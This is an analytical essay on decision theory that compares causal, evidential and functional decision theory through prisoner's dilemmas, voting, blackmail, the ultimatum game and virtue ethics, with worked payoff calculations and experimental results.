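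By dominance reasoning, a follower of CDT who would defect whatever they learned about the other player's choice should also defect without knowing it. A desire to repay kindness explains why some people cooperate with a cooperator, but not why they would cooperate more when they don't know what the other player chose. If we treat Shafir and Tversky's rates as shares of players, at most 19% (3% + 16%) would have cooperated after learning at least one of the two possible choices. So at least 18% cooperated without knowing the other player's choice, although they would have defected whatever they had learned.

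A simple version of FDT doesn't fit the results either. It treats the two players' choices as a single output even after one player learns what the other chose, just as the hitchhiker still has to pay after she reaches the city. A player who cooperates because she thinks the other person reasons as she does should therefore still cooperate after learning that he has cooperated. But cooperation fell from 37% to 16% when players learned this.

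A more careful version of FDT can explain the fall in cooperation. The other player chose without any information, so his choice might depend on how people like him choose in ignorance. A player who knows his choice is in a situation he never faced, so her defecting doesn't imply that he would have defected. EDT can explain the fall too, because once she knows what he did, her own choice gives her no further evidence about it.

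But people may have cooperated for other reasons. Shafir and Tversky thought that players who don't know the other's choice often fail to think through what they would do in each possible case. They also discussed "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence something although they don't believe it can. Xin and colleagues analysed how quickly their students responded and found that the students' considered preference for defecting was weaker when they didn't know the other player's choice, as we would expect if uncertainty made the case for defecting harder to see.

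Theorists have also built models that fit the behaviour. In Daley and Sadowski's *Foundations for Cooperation in the Prisoners’ Dilemma*, players act as if their expectations of others vary with their own choice, and this effect is stronger for some players than for others. Nasu and Maruyama instead allow players to have mixed expectations about the other's choice, and prove that their model can reproduce any three rates of defection strictly between 0 and 100%. The model would therefore have fitted the opposite result equally well, so its fit is little evidence of how the players reasoned.

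### How alike are ordinary people?

Some writers sympathetic to theories like FDT doubt that these theories matter much for human choices. Wei Dai, whose updateless theory led to FDT, thinks it probably gives most people the same advice as standard decision theory, including about voting, giving to charity and having children. Dai's reason, in a comment quoted in *Application of functional updateless timeless decision theory to everyday life*, is that "logical correlations between ordinary humans are probably pretty low". Dai calls this an intuition and admits not knowing how to do the calculation.

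How high the correlation has to be depends on the choice. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, let w be the chance that the other player's choice will match hers because they reason alike. Otherwise, suppose he is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The two choices are then worth:

- **Cooperate:** 3w + 1.5(1 − w)
- **Defect:** w + 3(1 − w)

Cooperating is better only if w is above 3/7, or about 43%. If Dai is right, w will rarely be that high for two selfish strangers, so under FDT they should defect.

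Weak links between people's decisions can matter more in an election because there are so many of them. Suppose 50,000 of Kang's supporters stayed at home, and each had a 2% chance of deciding as Nora did because they reason alike. On average, about 1,000 of them would match her decision for that reason, which is enough votes to reverse the result. If the chance were 0.2%, only about 100 would. An intuition that the correlation is "low" isn't enough to tell which chance is closer to the truth.

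Caspar Oesterheld has written about cooperating with similar reasoners across the universe, but according to the same page, he gives three reasons why such cooperation matters less on Earth. Earth has relatively few people, so the direct effects of our actions dominate. Most people don't reason that they should cooperate because others who think like them will do the same. And where people could cooperate for that reason, they can also do so by causal means.

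The last reason is persuasive for trade and promises, where people can use contracts and reputations. It is weaker for elections because Nora can't make contracts with thousands of strangers, although she could campaign for Kang and persuade some of them to vote.

*The strange philosophy that convinced me to vote*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to get around the shortage of similar people by arguing that a large enough universe contains beings who are effectively identical to the post's author and who will vote if he does. But a duplicate of him on a distant planet votes in a different election. The duplicates multiply the time and effort spent on voting along with the benefits, so for a voter who cares about everyone, they don't change whether CDT recommends voting.

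### Measuring the link

Some evidence suggests that a person's own choices help predict other people's. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* cites research by the psychologist Joachim Krueger in which people tended to judge more accurately how common a response was if they had first said how they would respond. But people who read the same news or grew up in similar places may choose alike even if their choices don't depend on any shared reasoning.

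Researchers could measure the link by giving many people, separately, the same long series of imagined elections that vary in closeness, stakes and the time needed to vote. Changing one voter's mind wouldn't work, because that would have no effect on the others. The most informative cases would be the ones a person finds hard and sometimes answers differently when asked again. If people with Nora's outlook tend to make the same choice in these cases, even after researchers allow for their backgrounds, they may share the reasoning that settles her decision. If tiredness or a passing mood settles her decision instead, w is close to zero for people who are undecided, however similarly they vote in general.

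Another experiment could show whether people act on such a link. Researchers could pair each player in a prisoner's dilemma with someone whose past choices had matched hers either 90% or 50% of the time, and tell her which. Partners in both groups would have cooperated equally often overall. If she expects the match to continue, the scores used above make cooperating with the 90% partner worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. With the 50% partner, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 3.

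A selfish follower of FDT who attributed the matches to shared reasoning would therefore cooperate only with the 90% partner, as would a selfish follower of EDT. A selfish follower of CDT would defect against both. Some players might be kinder to people who resemble them, so the researchers should also ask each player to divide some money with each partner, who has no say in the split. If she gives the 90% partner no more than the other, kindness is unlikely to explain why she cooperates more with the 90% partner in the game.

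## When does following a predictable policy leave a person worse off?

Keeping promises does better on average only when the cost is small compared with the benefit. In the examples so far, the cost was fixed in advance, at $1,000 for the hitchhiker and $1,200 for the borrower. But the person deciding whether to trust someone often sets the price. If she knows that the other person will keep any bargain that leaves him better off than no bargain, she can ask for nearly everything the bargain is worth to him.

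### The decent driver

In a variant of the hitchhiker story, the driver values saving a life at $6 and the detour would cost her $5, so she would rescue the passenger for nothing if she had to. She would rather charge him, and she can foresee what he would do at any price. She names one fare and would drive away if he refused it, so she picks the highest fare that he will both promise to pay and actually pay. The passenger values his life at $1,000,000 and keeping his word at $200. He can't bargain, and he doesn't know how she chose the fare.

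A passenger who follows CDT will pay on arrival only if the fare is below the $200 that keeping his word is worth to him, so the driver asks for $199.99. A passenger who follows FDT compares paying with dying in the desert, so he will pay any fare below $1,000,200, and the driver asks for $1,000,199.99.

| Passenger follows | Fare | Passenger's gain | Driver's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $199.99 | $1,000,000.01 | $200.99 |
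| FDT | $1,000,199.99 | $0.01 | $1,000,200.99 |

The passengers' gains include the $200 value of honesty in both cases. Both men survive, but the follower of FDT has paid almost as much as his survival was worth to him.

Defenders of FDT can reply that he would have refused if he had known how the driver set the fare. If his policy were to promise no more than one cent, she would foresee this and ask for one cent, because even a free rescue leaves her $1 better off. He would then gain $1,000,199.99, which is more than the follower of CDT gets. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals when a person's beliefs are accurate, and this passenger wrongly believes that the fare doesn't depend on what he would be willing to pay.

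That reply defends the theory but is less help to the passenger, because ordinary people often lack this knowledge. An online shop, for example, may have years of data about a customer who knows nothing about how the shop sets its prices.

A passenger who is unsure how the driver would have treated a refuser can weigh the possibilities. A fare of $900,000 leaves him about $100,000 better off than dying, so under FDT he should refuse it if there is more than a 10% chance that the driver would have asked a refuser for next to nothing. For a fare of $1,000, the chance would have to be above 99.9%. He should therefore pay modest fares and may have reason to refuse enormous ones. But a driver who knew the passenger's estimate of that chance could still charge him the most he would be willing to pay.

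The follower of CDT did well because the driver was willing to help him cheaply. If the detour cost her $300, she would lose $94.01 by rescuing him for $199.99, so she would leave him to die. She would still rescue the follower of FDT, who would keep a promise to pay more. A limit on how much someone will give up to keep his word protects him from being overcharged, but it also rules out bargains that require him to give up more than that.

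### Paying a blackmailer

A blackmailer profits from people who predictably give in. Schwarz imagines a victim who can keep a secret that would ruin him hidden by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people will respond, though not infallible. The victim is certain he will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone else.

Under CDT, someone who is being blackmailed should pay. Under FDT, he should refuse if the blackmailer is reliable enough at predicting whether he will pay, because blackmailers seldom threaten people who they know will never pay. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to someone who has already been threatened, since "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

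A comment under Schwarz's post relays a reply from the LessWrong user dxu, who argues that the story leaves open whether the person reading the threat is real or exists only in the blackmailer's forecast, and that if he refuses, he probably exists only in the forecast. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. Dxu's argument resembles Critch's argument about imagined people, and it has the same weakness when the predictor is an ordinary person who judges others by rough signs.

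FDT recommends paying some blackmailers and refusing others. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has written a program that publishes a secret unless her victim pays her $1,000 within a day. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program herself, so she runs it only if she expects him to pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Refusers then lose $900 on average, while people who would pay always lose $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing. If her error rate were 0.11%, refusers would lose $1,100 on average, and FDT would recommend paying.

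The same calculation weakens Schwarz's example. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing to pay the $1 only when the blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. No human blackmailer is likely to be that accurate. Critics sometimes assume even more accuracy. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, defends FDT against a case in which the blackmailer has a 1 in 10^100 chance of picking someone who won't pay. Such cases may still show that FDT is false, but they give little reason to think it would ruin anyone in practice.

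### How many blackmailers predict first?

Some blackmailers study their victims, and others threaten everybody. Suppose a share f of them forecast how each person will respond, make no mistakes, and threaten only people who will pay. The rest threaten everyone and carry out the threat against anyone who refuses. If D is the amount they demand and H is the harm they can do, a person loses on average, for each blackmailer who comes across him:

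- **If he would pay:** D
- **If he would refuse:** (1 − f)H

Refusing is the better policy when f is above 1 − D/H.

| Demand | Harm if the secret comes out | Refusing is better if the share who predict is above |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,000,000 | 99.9999% |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| $1,000 | $5,000 | 80% |
| $1,000 | $1,500 | 33% |

A policy of never paying a blackmailer makes most sense when paying would be nearly as bad as the threatened harm. It makes little sense against a swindler who emails the same threat to a million addresses, because he hasn't predicted anything about the people who receive it.

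But that swindler may not carry out his threats, since he seldom gains anything by it. If he carries out one in ten, refusing to pay $1,000 to protect a $5,000 secret costs $500 on average, so CDT also recommends refusing. Suppose instead that half of all blackmailers predict whether a victim will pay before they make a threat. CDT then recommends paying $1,000 whenever the expected harm from refusing is above $1,000, while FDT recommends paying only when it is above $2,000. The two theories disagree only when the expected harm is between $1,000 and $2,000. Even then, a follower of CDT might refuse because paying once could bring further demands, which Schwarz's story rules out.

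Schwarz adds that pride can protect a follower of CDT. Someone who would rather face ruin than submit will refuse, and blackmailers who recognise this will leave him alone. But his pride has to be strong. If the demand is $1,000 and the harm is $5,000, refusing must be worth more than $4,000 to him for its own sake. He will also suffer the harm whenever a blackmailer fails to notice his pride.

EDT exposes its followers to a stranger kind of extortion. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A predictor who never lies or errs learns whether this is true and sends her a letter only in two cases: the house is sound and she will respond by paying him $1,000, or it has termites and she won't pay. After she gets the letter, paying would prove that the house is sound, so EDT recommends paying, even though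 this has no effect on termites. A person with this policy gets the letter only when her house is sound, and then loses $1,000. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

### Refusing an unfair share

The ultimatum game raises a similar problem about bargaining. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, both get nothing. The players are anonymous and play only once. A responder who follows CDT and cares only about money will accept $1, because it is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this will offer her $1 and keep $9.

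She could adopt a policy of rejecting anything below $5. But people disagree about what is fair, and a proposer who sincerely thought $4.99 was a fair offer would then leave them both with nothing. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes a more flexible policy that Yudkowsky suggested. If the responder considers $5 fair, she accepts a lower offer of q dollars with this probability:

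**(5 / (10 − q))^1.01**

Without the exponent, she would accept an offer of q with probability 5/(10 − q). The proposer keeps 10 − q if she accepts, so he would average (10 − q) × 5/(10 − q) = $5 whatever he offered, and would gain nothing by offering her less. The exponent slightly lowers her chance of accepting, so his average drops just below $5, and it drops further the less he offers.

| Offer | Chance that she rejects it | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
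|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 17% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 29% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $1 | 45% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

A proposer who knows her policy does best by offering $5. If he doesn't know it and offers $4, she gets 67 cents less on average than she would by accepting. Suppose some proposers can predict her response, and offer her $5 if she follows this policy and $1 if she accepts everything. The others offer $4 to everybody. Her policy is better than accepting everything if more than about 14% of proposers can predict her response. That is far below most thresholds for blackmail, because rejecting an offer costs her so little.

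The same reasoning applies to the sale of a used car that is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer in town. If the owner thinks they should split the $3,000 gain equally, the fair price is $6,500. A buyer who offers $5,300 would keep $2,700 of the gain, so the owner should accept that offer slightly less than 1,500/2,700, or about 56%, of the time. Few sellers would actually randomize, but a buyer who can't tell whether the seller will walk away has a similar reason to offer more.

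A person could also deter some threats by refusing at random. The blackmailer with the computer program gains $1,000 if her victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if he refuses. If he pays 99.9% of the time, she loses an average of $1 per threat ($999 − $1,000), so she has no reason to threaten him. But if a refusal cost her only $10, he would have to refuse about 99% of the time to deter her.

### How people respond to low offers

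Real players reject some offers. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers in 2004 and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. A later meta-analysis of 96 studies, cited in *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), found an average offer of 41.5%.

The 16% is the average rejection rate over all offers, including the equal splits that people almost always accept. It is close to the 17% or so at which Yudkowsky's formula rejects an offer of 40%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the formula's rate is for that offer alone.

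The resemblance is weaker for lower offers. A responder following the formula would reject $2 out of $10 about 38% of the time, whereas most responders reject offers of 20% or less, according to *Social preferences across different populations*. But in an experiment by van Leeuwen and Alger, 81% of participants accepted splits as unequal as 85–15, which a responder following the formula would accept only 59% of the time. Ideas of a normal offer also vary. *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory* reports that average offers ranged from 26% to 58% in a cross-cultural study.

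Even a perfect match wouldn't show that individuals choose at random. If 17% of people always rejected $4 and everyone else always accepted it, a proposer facing a stranger would have the same reason to offer $5 as if each person had a 17% chance of rejecting $4.

*Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* suggests that people in these experiments behave more like followers of theories such as FDT than like followers of CDT, although they don't reason in either way. The comparison is fair only if followers of CDT care about nothing but money. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) reviews evidence that people reject low offers out of spite and a wish to enforce fairness. Either motive could lead a follower of CDT to turn down $1.

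The same review describes experiments in which responders rejected fewer low offers when they had to wait before answering, and more when they had to answer quickly. This suggests that anger plays a part, because someone who rejected low offers as a good policy should have the same reason to reject them after a delay.

### Opponents who predict the policy

Followers of FDT can also exploit followers of CDT. If a proposer who follows CDT knows that a responder who follows FDT will reject anything below $9, he will offer $9 and keep $1. But other people can use the same tactic against followers of FDT.

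*Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player has a third option that costs both of them $100. Suppose the first player follows CDT and can predict the second player, who follows a theory in the same family as FDT. His policy is to defect if she cooperates and to use the third option if she does anything else. She foresees this and cooperates, even though he will then defect.

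He might instead face a more cunning opponent, who works out which policy he would choose and uses the third option unless he would cooperate whatever she did. When he compares policies, unconditional cooperation gives him the best result, so under FDT's formula he should surrender. FDT's defenders think he should refuse, but they haven't found a general way to derive this and call it an open problem. FDT can therefore handle blackmailers who give up when they predict a refusal, but not yet those who make their threats first and expect the victim to adapt.

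### Judging the act or the policy

The Bomb case is an extreme version of this sacrifice. In MacAskill's original version, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, avoiding the bomb costs $100 instead of a few hours of cleaning, and under FDT the person should still take the box with the bomb. The predictor almost never errs, so even if her death were as bad as losing a thousand trillion dollars, that policy would cost her only a billionth of a dollar on average and save her $100. MacAskill objects that taking the bomb violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the one with the better result.

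The hitchhiker, unlike the person facing the bomb, has already benefited from her policy. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who criticises FDT, offers a case that tests whether this matters. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes only those it expects to cut off a leg thirty years later, painfully and for no benefit. A woman who wakes up and enjoys those thirty years has benefited from her policy as much as the hitchhiker did, yet it seems absurd that she should now cut off her leg. People who would pay the driver but keep the leg may be responding to a debt of gratitude, since the driver helped the hitchhiker. FDT's case for paying doesn't depend on that debt.

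Schwarz describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. The man thinks that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore tells him to have children, although his decision can't affect whether he was born. Had he followed CDT, he would have stayed childless and been much happier.

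Critics of FDT judge the act in the situation the person has actually reached, while defenders judge the policy across all the situations it might have led to. Schwarz points out that each side can claim its followers do better. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who follow CDT lose less, but people known to follow FDT face fewer blackmailers. He thinks a theory should give good results in a wide range of situations, however they came about, and by that standard he favours CDT. He admits he can't prove this is the right standard.

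Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare people's overall results, but only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how people act and not on which theory they use. They imagine an "alphabetical decision theory" that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could enrich everyone who used it, but that wouldn't make it a good theory. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no precise definition of fairness. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the chooser can't control.

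MacAskill thinks part of the trouble is that Yudkowsky and Soares don't say clearly what they are evaluating. We can assess acts, characters, rules or ways of deciding, and a person with the best character won't always perform the best acts. He compares this with chess, where checkmate decides who wins, but players do better by following rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. Causal decision theorists already separate acts from dispositions in the hitchhiker's case, and they can do the same for a blackmailer's victim. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who suspects the two camps disagree largely about what decision theory is for and what words like "right" mean.

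The disagreement is practical as well as verbal, because the person holding the blackmailer's letter has to pay or refuse. Distinguishing her act from her character explains why she might wish she were different, but refusing would still harm her just as much now. The case for judging policies is strongest when the same person can expect both the gains and the losses from a policy, as someone who bargains every week can, but the person facing the bomb gets only the loss.

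### Defectors hidden among cooperators

A policy can also leave its followers worse off than people who exploit it. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai describes a population in which most people follow theories like FDT and a few, whom nobody can identify, follow CDT. They play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in random pairs. The CDT followers do better, and Dai lists this among the open problems of decision theory.

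Let h be the share of the population that follows CDT. With the scores used earlier, if the followers of FDT cooperate, the averages are:

- **Followers of FDT:** 3(1 − h)
- **Followers of CDT:** 5(1 − h) + h

If one person in ten follows CDT, followers of FDT average 2.7 and followers of CDT average 4.6. A follower of FDT can't get the higher score by deciding to defect, because everyone who reasons as she does would also defect and they would all get 1. Cooperating is better for them as a group as long as 3(1 − h) is above 1, where h is the share of the population that follows CDT. This holds until h reaches two-thirds. Gauthier's constrained maximisers face the same difficulty when they can't recognise cheats.

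FDT followers might threaten to defect against everyone if CDT followers appeared among them. That threat could deter people who were choosing which theory to adopt, but it wouldn't deter a child who grew up reasoning differently.

In the ultimatum game, too, if proposers can't tell responders apart, those who accept everything get the generous offers that other people's rejections have encouraged, without losing money by rejecting any themselves. *Altruistic behavior pays* notes that, by standard evolutionary arguments, people who reject low offers should therefore eventually disappear.

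In Dai's population, too, if people copied whoever was doing best, or if the more successful had more children, CDT followers would become more common. Once they made up more than two-thirds of the population, the remaining FDT followers would do better by defecting as well, and everyone's average would fall to 1.

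## Do the virtues fit either theory?

Most people who think the hitchhiker should pay her driver would probably appeal to virtues such as honesty or gratitude, without mentioning policies or predictions. Some defenders of FDT think their theory makes better sense of the virtues than CDT does.

### What a virtue is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* describes a virtue as an excellent trait of character that "goes all the way down", unlike a habit such as drinking tea. A virtue is a settled disposition to notice, value, feel and want certain things, and to act in certain ways. An honest person is likely to notice when something true she said has misled someone, and to be bothered by it.

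A virtue also involves acting for the right reasons. Wedgwood, in *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics*, recalls Aristotle's distinction between doing a just act and acting justly. Someone who does a just act only because it happens to serve her wicked plans doesn't act justly. Alfano (2013) says in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics* that we usually explain virtuous acts by citing a reason characteristic of the virtue. If Albert is honest, his reason for admitting that he didn't enjoy his dinner is that any other answer would deceive the person who asked.

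The philosopher John McDowell adds that a virtue involves a kind of knowledge. He argues in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that a kind person sees that the situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason. A lioness defending her cubs acts from instinct, so we call her courageous only in a loose sense.

### The case for an analogy

Virtue ethics and FDT both concern more than the single act. A generous person gives when she has the chance and would also have given on occasions that never arose, much as a policy in FDT covers situations that never arise. Some followers of timeless decision theory, FDT's predecessor, therefore think virtue ethics reflects the same idea. They want to be the kind of person who takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and they compare honour to the ability to make credible commitments.

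The analogy works best for virtues such as honesty, fairness and honour, which allow people with different aims to rely on one another. CDT can recommend acting on these virtues when people deal with each other repeatedly and don't know when their dealings will end, but FDT can also recommend it in some one-shot interactions. FDT recommends that people keep many of the commitments they have made, and sometimes commitments they would have made if they had thought of them in time, which is close to what people mean by honour.

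Kindness fits less well. We owe it to infants and animals, who can't act on predictions of what we'll do. Even if love developed because it helps people cooperate, most people would still want it if it stopped being useful.

Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* is closer to virtue ethics than FDT is, because it evaluates dispositions directly. It builds on Gauthier's view that a disposition is rational if the person who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other. Fisher identifies problems in Gauthier's version and tries to repair them. Fisher thinks intuitions about particular cases give no strong reason to prefer either this theory or CDT, and argues instead that the disposition-based theory better serves the purposes for which people use the notion of rationality.

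Whether this is right depends on what we need a standard for. Parents raising a child, or a firm choosing a partner, need one for judging lasting dispositions. The hitchhiker at the cash machine needs to decide what to do now, and a causal decision theorist can say that this decision calls for a different standard.

Fisher's theory can also differ from FDT over timing. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box before a person is born, based on facts that will later shape her character. She had no dispositions then, and readers have disagreed about whether she should take one box under Fisher's theory. This question doesn't arise for FDT, which evaluates her choice by what depends on the output of her decision procedure, no matter when the predictor worked it out.

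### Where the analogy breaks down

FDT takes a person's aims as given, while virtue ethics also judges those aims. Consider a loan shark who has every late payer beaten, even when a beating costs him more than the debt is worth. His customers know this, so they pay on time. He keeps his word and may be following FDT perfectly, but nobody would call him virtuous.

Having a virtue also differs from seeming to have it. *Aligning to Virtues*, a 2026 forum post about what values to give AI systems, describes virtues as traits that govern cooperation among many agents. One commenter objected that virtue ethics aims at looking virtuous instead of producing good results, and others replied that it aims at being virtuous.

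The commenter's objection better describes what selfish people want under FDT. If a predictor never errs, people can seem honest to it only by being honest. But participants in the 1993 experiment on predicting cooperation expected most of the defectors to cooperate, and when people are this easy to fool, selfish followers of FDT may lose more than they gain by being honest. Honest people don't tell the truth mainly to be trusted.

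### Four tests

Four cases help separate virtue from a concern with having been predicted. In each, nobody's earlier conduct depended on what the person would decide, nobody else will find out, and the person has made no binding arrangement. A person with purely self-interested aims cares only about their own money and safety.

Ruth gave her piano to her neighbour Owen after he promised to put flowers on her husband's grave once she died. She was a poor judge of character and would have believed anyone with a pleasant voice. Ruth has since died, and the flowers would cost Owen $20.

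A selfish Owen should keep his money under CDT, because the flowers will bring him nothing. He should also keep it under FDT, because Ruth would have given him the piano even if he were going to break his promise, so her trust didn't depend on his decision. A faithful person buys the flowers because he promised to, and may feel that Ruth's trusting nature gives him even more reason to do so.

If Owen cares about Ruth's good, the answer depends on what he thinks her good includes. Flowers can't make her life happier now that it is over. But if he cares whether her wishes are fulfilled after her death, and this matters to him more than $20, he should buy the flowers under both theories.

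Leo's six-year-old niece offers to sell him a stamp for $5 and asks him whether that is a fair price. He knows it is worth $200. She trusts every adult in the family and can't tell which of them would cheat her, so under both theories a selfish Leo should say yes and make $195, whereas an honest person would tell her what the stamp is worth.

If Leo cares enough about his niece, both theories also recommend telling her. But caring about someone's welfare isn't the same as being honest. Suppose she later asks whether her hamster suffered before it died, and it did. If Leo values only her happiness, both theories may recommend a comforting lie. *Aligning to Virtues* points out that a person strongly committed to honesty is much harder to talk into a white lie than someone who judges acts by their consequences. CDT and FDT can reproduce this resistance only if Leo values honesty itself, as Clara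 may have done when she paid the plumber.

**Kindness to a stranger.** Mei finds a foreign visitor's passport at a railway station. Posting it home would cost her $15 and save him $200, but he will never know who sent it. A selfish follower of CDT leaves it on the ground.

FDT could give a selfish Mei a reason to post the passport if other people who find passports reason as she does. Suppose she is as likely to lose a passport as to find one, and getting hers back would also save her $200. Let w be the chance that whoever found hers would make the same choice as she does because they reason alike. Posting is then worth 200w − 15 to her, so she should post it if w is above 7.5%. If Wei Dai is right that the links between ordinary people's decisions are weak, w may be lower than that.

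A kind person posts the passport because its owner needs it, without considering how other people reason. If Mei gives the stranger's good more than 7.5% of the weight she gives her own, CDT and FDT both recommend posting it, whatever w is. A little concern for him can therefore justify posting the passport, just as a small link between strangers' decisions can, and such concern is much easier to observe in people.

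**Courage on an empty platform.** Alfano recounts how Wesley Autrey saved a stranger, Cameron Hollopeter, in New York in 2007. Hollopeter had a seizure and fell onto the subway tracks. Autrey jumped down and held him in the trench between the rails while a train passed over them, close enough to leave grease on Autrey's cap. The mayor later gave Autrey a medal.

Suppose a man sees a stranger fall in the same way, but the platform is empty and there will be no medal. The stranger's fall had nothing to do with expecting a rescue. If the man jumps, there is a 90% chance that both will live and a 10% chance that both will die. If he doesn't, the stranger will die. Under both theories, he should stay on the platform if he is selfish and jump if he values the stranger's life at more than a ninth of his own.

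A courageous person would probably jump, given these odds. Courage takes the odds into account, since jumping with one chance in a thousand of success would be rash. But it also involves a fitting response to fear, which neither theory's formula describes.

| Case | Selfish person under CDT | Selfish person under FDT | Person who values the other's good, under either theory | Virtuous person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
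| Promise to Ruth | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps it, if her wishes still count | Keeps it |
| Niece's stamp | Deceives her | Deceives her | Tells the truth, but may tell a comforting lie about the hamster | Tells the truth |
| Stranger's passport | Leaves it | Leaves it, unless finders' decisions are linked closely enough | Posts it | Posts it |
| Empty platform | Stays put | Stays put | Jumps, if the stranger's life matters enough to him | Jumps, if the odds are reasonable |

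The virtuous person has no selfish version, because part of having these virtues is caring about other people and about keeping one's word to them. The difference between selfish and unselfish aims explains almost everything in the table. Changing from CDT to FDT matters only in the passport case, and only if strangers' decisions are linked.

A defender of FDT could reply that people can't switch their virtues on and off. If Owen has a single disposition that makes him faithful to everyone, he will be faithful to Ruth too, and the trust he gains from better judges of character may be worth far more than $20. But Owen can tell a trusting old neighbour from a shrewd bank manager, so he could keep his promises only to people who would have seen through him. The defender has to explain why this selective policy would leave him worse off. Owen might lose trust if other people can tell that he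 checks whether he could fool someone before deciding to keep a promise.

### One thought too many

People do seem to care what their friends are thinking. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits this in such situations, Williams says he has "one thought too many", since his wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough for him.

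A follower of FDT seems to have even more to think about. Suppose Ines drives through the night to be with a friend whose father has died. She explains that her friend would not have become close to her without expecting such loyalty, and that the expectation depended on how she would decide tonight. The friend may be glad of the company but would surely rather hear that Ines came because she was needed. A selfish follower of CDT who came to protect her reputation would be no better.

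Decision theorists can reply that their theories provide a standard for judging acts and needn't provide the motive. Ines can get in the car without thinking about theory, and her decision can still be correct according to FDT. Not thinking about it might even be the better choice under FDT, if her friends would notice her doing so and trust her less.

This reply is reasonable, but it creates a problem for FDT. If friends respond badly to people who are loyal on FDT's grounds, followers of FDT can have reason to wish they decided differently, which is the flaw that Yudkowsky and Soares find in CDT. Friendship also isn't a "fair" problem in their sense, because friends care why someone acted. FDT's claim to produce the best results therefore doesn't cover some of the relationships in which loyalty matters most.

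Virtue ethics has a similar problem. In 1976, Michael Stocker complained that modern ethical theories separate people's reasons from their motives, and called the result "moral schizophrenia". Alfano applies this complaint to virtue ethics. Someone who isn't yet virtuous may have to ask what a virtuous person would do in her place. If Ines comes to her friend's house because a loyal person would, she too has an extra thought.

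The problem is less serious for virtue ethics because it mainly affects people who are still learning. Once Ines is fully loyal, her friend's grief both moves her and justifies the journey. CDT and FDT can come close to this if Ines values her friend's good, since the friend's need then makes the journey worthwhile by either theory's standard. The gap between motive and justification is widest for a person with selfish aims, whichever theory she follows.

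### The value of not looking

If friends dislike calculation, avoiding it may leave a person better off, even judged only by gains and losses. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) note that we are impressed by a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, and suspicious of one who first asks how many pages it has.

Their model, the envelope game, has two players. In each round, the first player receives a sealed envelope that contains the size of the temptation to cheat, which is usually low but occasionally high. She chooses whether to open it, and then she cooperates or cheats. The second player sees whether she looked and what she did, and either continues the relationship or ends it. If he continues, another round may follow. He would rather have no partner than one who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

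Let a be what the first player earns in each round by cooperating, and n the chance of another round. An unbroken partnership is then worth a/(1 − n) to her. Let L be the chance that the temptation is low. If the second player leaves anyone who looks, it pays her to cooperate without looking when:

**a/(1 − n) ≥ L × (low temptation) + (1 − L) × (high temptation)**

The right side is the average temptation. If the second player instead puts up with looking and leaves only when she cheats, she will see the high temptation whenever it comes. Cooperation then lasts only if:

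**a/(1 − n) ≥ high temptation**

Suppose she earns $1 a round and the chance of another round is 90%, so the partnership is worth $10. Cheating brings $2 in 80% of rounds and $30 in the rest. If she looks in the envelope, she will cheat as soon as she sees $30. If she doesn't look, cheating is worth $7.60 on average, so she prefers the $10. Her partner can therefore trust her only if she doesn't look.

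Each player is then responding as well as possible to the other, which game theorists call an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the second player always leaves, so the first may as well always cheat. Hoffman and colleagues also ran simulations from thousands of random mixtures of strategies, in which populations gradually copied the most successful ones. Some populations settled on cooperating without looking, and others on constant cheating. This suggests that people could come to feel that looking is wrong without working out why it benefits them not to look.

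The model also explains why nobody minds calculation in some cases. A business partner who looks at the temptation before deciding will still cooperate if even the largest temptation is worth less than the partnership. People also have little reason to worry about cheating that does little harm.

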